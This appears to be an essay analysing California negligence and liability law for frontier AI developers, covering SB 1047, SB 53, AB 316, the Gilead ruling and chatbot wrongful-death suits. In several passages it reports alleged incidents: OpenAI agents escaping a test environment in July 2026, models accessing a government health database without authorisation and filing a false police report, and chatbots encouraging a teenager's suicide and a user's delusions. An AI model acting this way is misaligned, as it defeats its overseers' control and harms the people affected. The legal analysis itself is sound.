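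Suppose a lab must decide whether its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The answers are worth $10 million a year to users, but the lab earns $1 million from them. The answers also enable $3 million a year of harm that no worthwhile precaution would prevent. Under strict liability, the lab would lose $2 million a year by answering, so it refuses, and society loses $7 million of net benefit. A $50 million research grant doesn't change that decision, because the lab keeps the grant either way. Only a payment of more than $2 million a year tied to those answers would change it. Under negligence, the lab owes nothing as long as answering was reasonable.

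This argument is strong against strict liability for everything a general-purpose model might do, but weaker against strict liability for a few exceptional abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Few users need those abilities, and a mistake could kill thousands of people. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally imposed strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on the people who use dangerous things, not on those who sell them. That is a good prediction of how judges would rule, but a legislature could adopt a different rule. He also points out that negligence law would still have to deal with all other, more ordinary misuse.

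### Ball's offer of protection in exchange for certification

Ball had feared in August 2024 that a duty of reasonable care would become strict liability in practice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a way for developers to avoid that risk. The government could authorize private bodies to certify developers that met "a heightened standard of care". Participation would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive protection from tort liability when customers misused their models.

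Several bodies could compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Ball expects them to encourage precautions such as resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and government testing before release. The bodies would certify whole companies rather than individual models. He argues that rules based on a model's size quickly become outdated, and cites SB 1047 as one example. Developers had since greatly improved models through training after the main computing run, and he says many thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models.

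The protection would not extend to consumer-protection or civil-rights law. It also would not clearly cover the July 2026 escape, since no customer had misused the model. Ball's proposal therefore addresses the area where Ramakrishnan finds existing law least certain.

Both writers worry that liability could suppress useful technology, but they trust different people to prevent it. Suppose a lab has taken every worthwhile precaution and there remains a 1% chance each year that a criminal will use its model to do $1 billion of damage. If juries would wrongly find the lab careless half the time, its expected liability is

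1% × 50% × $1 billion = $5 million a year.

The lab might withdraw an ability that earns it $4 million a year and is worth $30 million to its users. Certification would remove that threat.

Suppose instead that the lab has overlooked a $1 million precaution that would halve the risk, reducing the expected damage by $5 million. The possibility of a negligence suit gives the lab a reason to keep looking for such precautions. A certified lab would have less reason to look if its certifier had also missed this one. Ball's system is better only if juries' mistakes do more harm than certifiers' mistakes, and nobody has enough experience with either to know.

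Ramakrishnan thinks judges can limit the damage juries do by ruling that a developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. He would also keep tort law after regulation arrives, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies and regulators may come to serve the industry. Ball's competing certifiers might make that problem worse if developers shopped for the most lenient one, though Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom".

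Other scholars would rely more on the industry's own standards. Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma have suggested judging AI developers somewhat as courts judge doctors, by the standards of their profession. *Catastrophic Liability*, also from 2025, uses industry standards to measure care. This approach would make lawsuits more predictable, but only once the profession has standards worth enforcing. Ball's certifiers might supply those standards sooner than they would develop through custom.

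Despite these differences, neither Ball nor Ramakrishnan thinks that lawsuits after a disaster are enough. As in 2024, Ramakrishnan worries that fear of liability can discourage companies from investigating dangers. He concludes that the country urgently needs regulators, or independent experts with legal authority, to check the companies' safety work before anyone is hurt. Although he defends negligence law, he does not think it could replace the testing, record-keeping and audits in SB 1047.

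### What the Gilead decision means for developers

The California Supreme Court made the supporters' position harder to defend on August 3, 2026. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, it voted 6–1 to order the dismissal of negligence claims by about 24,000 patients who had taken an HIV drug (Stempel, 2026, *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead*).

The patients conceded that the drug, known as TDF, was not defective. They alleged that Gilead had invented a less toxic alternative, TAF, and held it back to protect its profits. Gilead had compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people, stopped developing TAF in 2004, and resumed in 2010. Federal regulators approved TAF in 2015. The patients said they could have avoided injuries to their kidneys, bones and teeth if Gilead had moved faster.

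The Court of Appeal had let the case continue under the general duty of care in section 1714, which supporters of SB 1047 also relied on. Justice Groban agreed that this duty is the starting point, but said statutes, regulations and judicial decisions can define what it requires in a particular field. For manufacturers, decades of precedent had defined it as a duty to design, make and market products free from defects. He had "substantial doubt" that drug makers owed anything more when deciding which drugs to develop. He did not need to decide that question because the *Rowland* factors ruled out the claim either way.

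Several of his colleagues went further. According to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers*, four of the seven justices wrote or joined opinions sympathetic to requiring a defect. The firm represented trade groups that supported Gilead, but it acknowledged that the question remained formally open. The court did not decide what duty manufacturers in other industries owe.

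If courts treat AI models as products and require a defect, the victim of a cyberattack could not win just by showing that the developer was careless. Suppose a lab skips its safety tests but releases a model as safe as any that a careful lab could have built, and a criminal uses it to damage a factory. The factory's owner would lose because skipping the tests did not make the model defective.

She might win if a safer design was practical. Under one of California's tests for a design defect, jurors compare the danger of the design with the cost and drawbacks of an alternative. They could consider whether a better filter would have stopped the attacker without making the model much less useful. This is close to asking whether a reasonable developer would have installed the filter, but it concerns the finished model rather than the care that went into it. SB 1047 would have covered both by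 requiring careful testing and appropriate safeguards.

A developer could avoid strict products liability by persuading a court that its model was a service. It would then have trouble invoking the rule about defects, because ordinary negligence law applies to services. If it argued that the model was a product, it might gain that rule's protection but would face strict liability for some defects. Neither label is therefore clearly better for developers in every case.

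One precedent Groban cited, *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), concerned deliberate misuse. A gunman had killed eight people in and around a San Francisco law office, and victims sued the maker of his pistols. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claim, relying on a statute that limited suits against gun makers. The Legislature repealed that statute the following year and added the firearms provision now in section 1714. Lawmakers could also change the rule for AI developers by statute, and SB 1047 would have done so for the largest catastrophes.

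### How far the reasoning could extend to AI

Much of the *Gilead* opinion would be useful to an AI developer. Groban worried that jurors would use hindsight to second-guess complex scientific decisions made with incomplete information. He thought a duty might distort research priorities and discourage innovation. He also found the connection between Gilead's delay and the injuries too uncertain, since it depended on future trial results and on decisions by people outside the company. An attack with an AI model likewise depends on a decision by someone other than the developer.

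But the patients complained that Gilead had failed to offer them something safer. Groban repeated the principle from *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* that people owe a duty of care when they create a risk or make someone's position worse. A developer that releases a model able to hack into power stations has arguably created a new risk for people who never chose to use it. A closer parallel to the *Gilead* patients would be a customer who complained that a lab had kept its safer model private.

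Federal oversight is another important difference. Companies cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, usually after large trials. Groban relied on those rules to conclude that nobody could reliably know at an early stage whether TAF was safer. Frontier AI has no comparable approval process. A developer could argue that this makes the science even less certain and hindsight even more dangerous, while a victim could respond that nobody would judge a developer's care if courts also refused to.

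The second answer is more persuasive for developers that skip tests their competitors consider routine, because a jury can decide that a company should have run a well-known test without resolving a scientific controversy. The first answer is better when experts disagreed about whether any test could have revealed the danger. Gibson Dunn concluded that the opinion gives companies outside the drug industry "arguments by analogy, but not protection", and that also describes AI developers' position.

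### Lawsuits over suicides and violence

Most of the negligence suits that families have brought against AI developers concern chatbots used by people in distress. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known in California. Adam Raine killed himself at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

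OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), and that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used it. These facts, if true, would not by themselves defeat the family's case, because negligence need only be a substantial factor in a death, not its sole cause. The parents could argue that a vulnerable boy would have survived if the chatbot had responded differently.

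In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other suits and recommended that they proceed in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) called all 12 wrongful-death cases, but the motion for coordination described eight of the suits, of which five involved deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of the eight also alleged negligence per se. Murphy's order did not address whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

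A related pair of cases comes closer to the problem of misuse. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. A state suit concerns her death and a federal suit concerns his. OpenAI tried to pause the federal case, but Judge Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling was also procedural. The state case matters more for catastrophic harms because Adams was not the one talking to ChatGPT, so a court has to consider what a developer owes to someone whom a user attacks.

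A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would probably make the same arguments.

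California judges can also act before an injury. In April 2026, a woman said her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until a further hearing. The order concerned one known user, one alleged victim and an account that OpenAI had already suspended, so it is weak support for withdrawing a model from everyone because some unknown person might misuse it.

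| Dispute | Who was harmed or threatened | What the developer could have known about the person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine* | The user | His conversations over months |
| Killing of Suzanne Adams | The user's mother | The user's delusions, as he described them |
| Florida State shooting | Strangers | Disputed |
| Alleged stalker | A former girlfriend | She had identified him |
| Cyberattack on a utility by a disguised user | Thousands of strangers | Perhaps only a series of ordinary-looking requests |

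The last row is hypothetical, and it shows why a victory for the Raine family would not settle liability for catastrophic misuse. A court could hold that OpenAI must protect a teenager who confides in its chatbot, because the company has a relationship with him and can see what he writes. A utility has no such relationship with the company, so its lawyer would instead argue that releasing the model had increased the risk.

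Causation would also raise different problems. In *Raine*, the parties know which chatbot the boy used and can argue over the full transcript. A utility might never learn which model helped the attacker. Even if it did, it would have to show that the model made a real difference, which could be difficult if the attacker was already a skilled programmer.

Catastrophes would also cause indirect losses for large numbers of people. A California appeals court has refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against social media companies over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Courts might similarly resist claims by hospitals, employers and local governments against a developer for costs they incurred after an attack on someone else.

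A victory for the developers in the chatbot cases would not rule out liability for catastrophes. A judge might decide that a particular suicide was not foreseeable, or that the developer had done enough to prevent it. Neither conclusion would show that a lab had taken reasonable care to prevent an attack on a power grid. Future victims would benefit most from a general ruling that releasing an AI model creates a duty of care to people who do not use it.

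In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss negligence claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of a teenager who had died after using a companion chatbot. Ramakrishnan cites the decision as initial evidence that plaintiffs will be able to get such cases to a jury. But Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four others in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless. Settlements compensate families but set no precedent, and developers have an incentive to settle the cases they are most likely to lose.

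On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general, not including California's, announced suits against OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the accusations resembled claims that the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

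### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court that came much closer to SB 1047's subject. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of exposing the public to catastrophic risks. The plaintiffs want the companies to stop developing more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

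They rely on the Unfair Competition Law rather than seeking damages for negligence. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, which is difficult for someone who fears a future disaster to show. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an advocacy organization could meet this requirement by spending its resources to respond to a practice that threatened its mission.

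The nonprofits would still have to show that frontier development is unlawful or unfair. SB 1047 would have partly helped them, because violating its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk could have counted as an unlawful practice. But the bill would have supported an order against a dangerous release better than one against all further development, because it expressly allowed companies to train frontier models if they followed its rules.

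Much of the complaint uses the companies' own statements against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These statements would make it hard for the companies to claim that nobody could foresee a catastrophe, and in a negligence case they would support the first *Rowland* factor, foreseeability.

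The complaint also describes past incidents. It alleges that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the July escape, and that the company did not discover the attack until days later. Other models allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If proven, these allegations would be evidence that developers cannot reliably control their models. But the incidents caused far less damage than SB 1047's critical harms, and a judge may doubt that they justify stopping the whole industry.

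To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the harm was foreseeable and identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. The nonprofits say there is no reliable way to control these systems. If so, the only precaution is to stop developing them, and the burden B in Learned Hand's formula would be the entire value of future frontier models rather than the price of a filter. A judge would have to weigh that burden against a probability of harm on which experts disagree enormously. By contrast, a claim that a company should have watched its test environment more closely involves a modest burden and a harm that has already occurred.

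One piece of the plaintiffs' evidence could help defendants in later cases. To show how great the danger is, Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. But the availability of insurance is also a *Rowland* factor, so developers could argue that a risk nobody can insure should not give rise to a duty. However, that argument would protect companies most when the harm they threaten is greatest.

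### AB 316 and the defense that "the AI did it"

The California Legislature has so far changed negligence law for AI only slightly. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 prevents OpenAI from using its agents' autonomy as a defense, so the company can't avoid liability by arguing that the agents, rather than any employee, decided to leave the test environment in July. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the escape, or that the victim's own poor security contributed to the damage. A plaintiff still has to prove every element of negligence.

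AB 316 therefore doesn't impose strict liability, and it does little about misuse. If a criminal uses an AI system to attack a hospital, the developer will usually blame the criminal, not the system, and AB 316 doesn't address that defense. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care not to materially enable such attacks.

### SB 53 and the choice of disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on frontier AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former justice who wrote the *Southern California Gas Leak* opinion, was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, but did not propose a new standard of liability.

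Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that approach, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, even if no one is hurt. SB 1047's maximum penalties for the largest models would have been much higher, but would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

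The new law leaves out SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care. The Attorney General can penalize a developer for breaking a promise in its plan, but not merely for writing a worse plan than a careful developer would have. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which SB 1047's four factors were meant to prevent.

SB 53 may still affect negligence suits. Ramakrishnan points to a finding in the law that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The finding creates no enforceable duty, but a victim's lawyer could cite it to argue that recognizing a duty would be consistent with state policy, as the injured driver did with the liquor law in *Vesely v. Sager*. Developers would reply that the Legislature had considered a duty of care in 2024 and enacted disclosure rules instead.

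The published plans would probably be more useful in practice, because victims could cite them as evidence, much as they could have cited SB 1047's protocols. But SB 53 leaves judges to decide whether the company owed the victim a duty.

Lawmakers were more willing to authorize private lawsuits over chatbots. SB 243, another 2025 law, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. A family may therefore have a clearer claim against a company that breaks the rules for these chatbots than a city would have against a developer whose model helped someone attack its water supply.

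### New York's ban and the bills on certification and liability

New York came closer to adopting SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases. In June 2025, its Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to SB 53. Like California, New York now requires safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers and leaves negligence mainly to the courts.

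California also considered an exchange like the one Ball proposed. An early version of State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 offered developers certified by private bodies some protection in suits over personal injury and property damage. Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. Even without such statutory protection, a certificate can help a developer, because a jury may treat it as evidence, though not proof, of care.

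Some federal proposals would expand liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules based on products liability. According to a law firm's summary that Ramakrishnan quotes, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would impose a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. By its terms, that duty would cover users, such as a teenager who confides in a chatbot, but not third parties, such as people living near a chemical plant that somebody else used the chatbot to attack.
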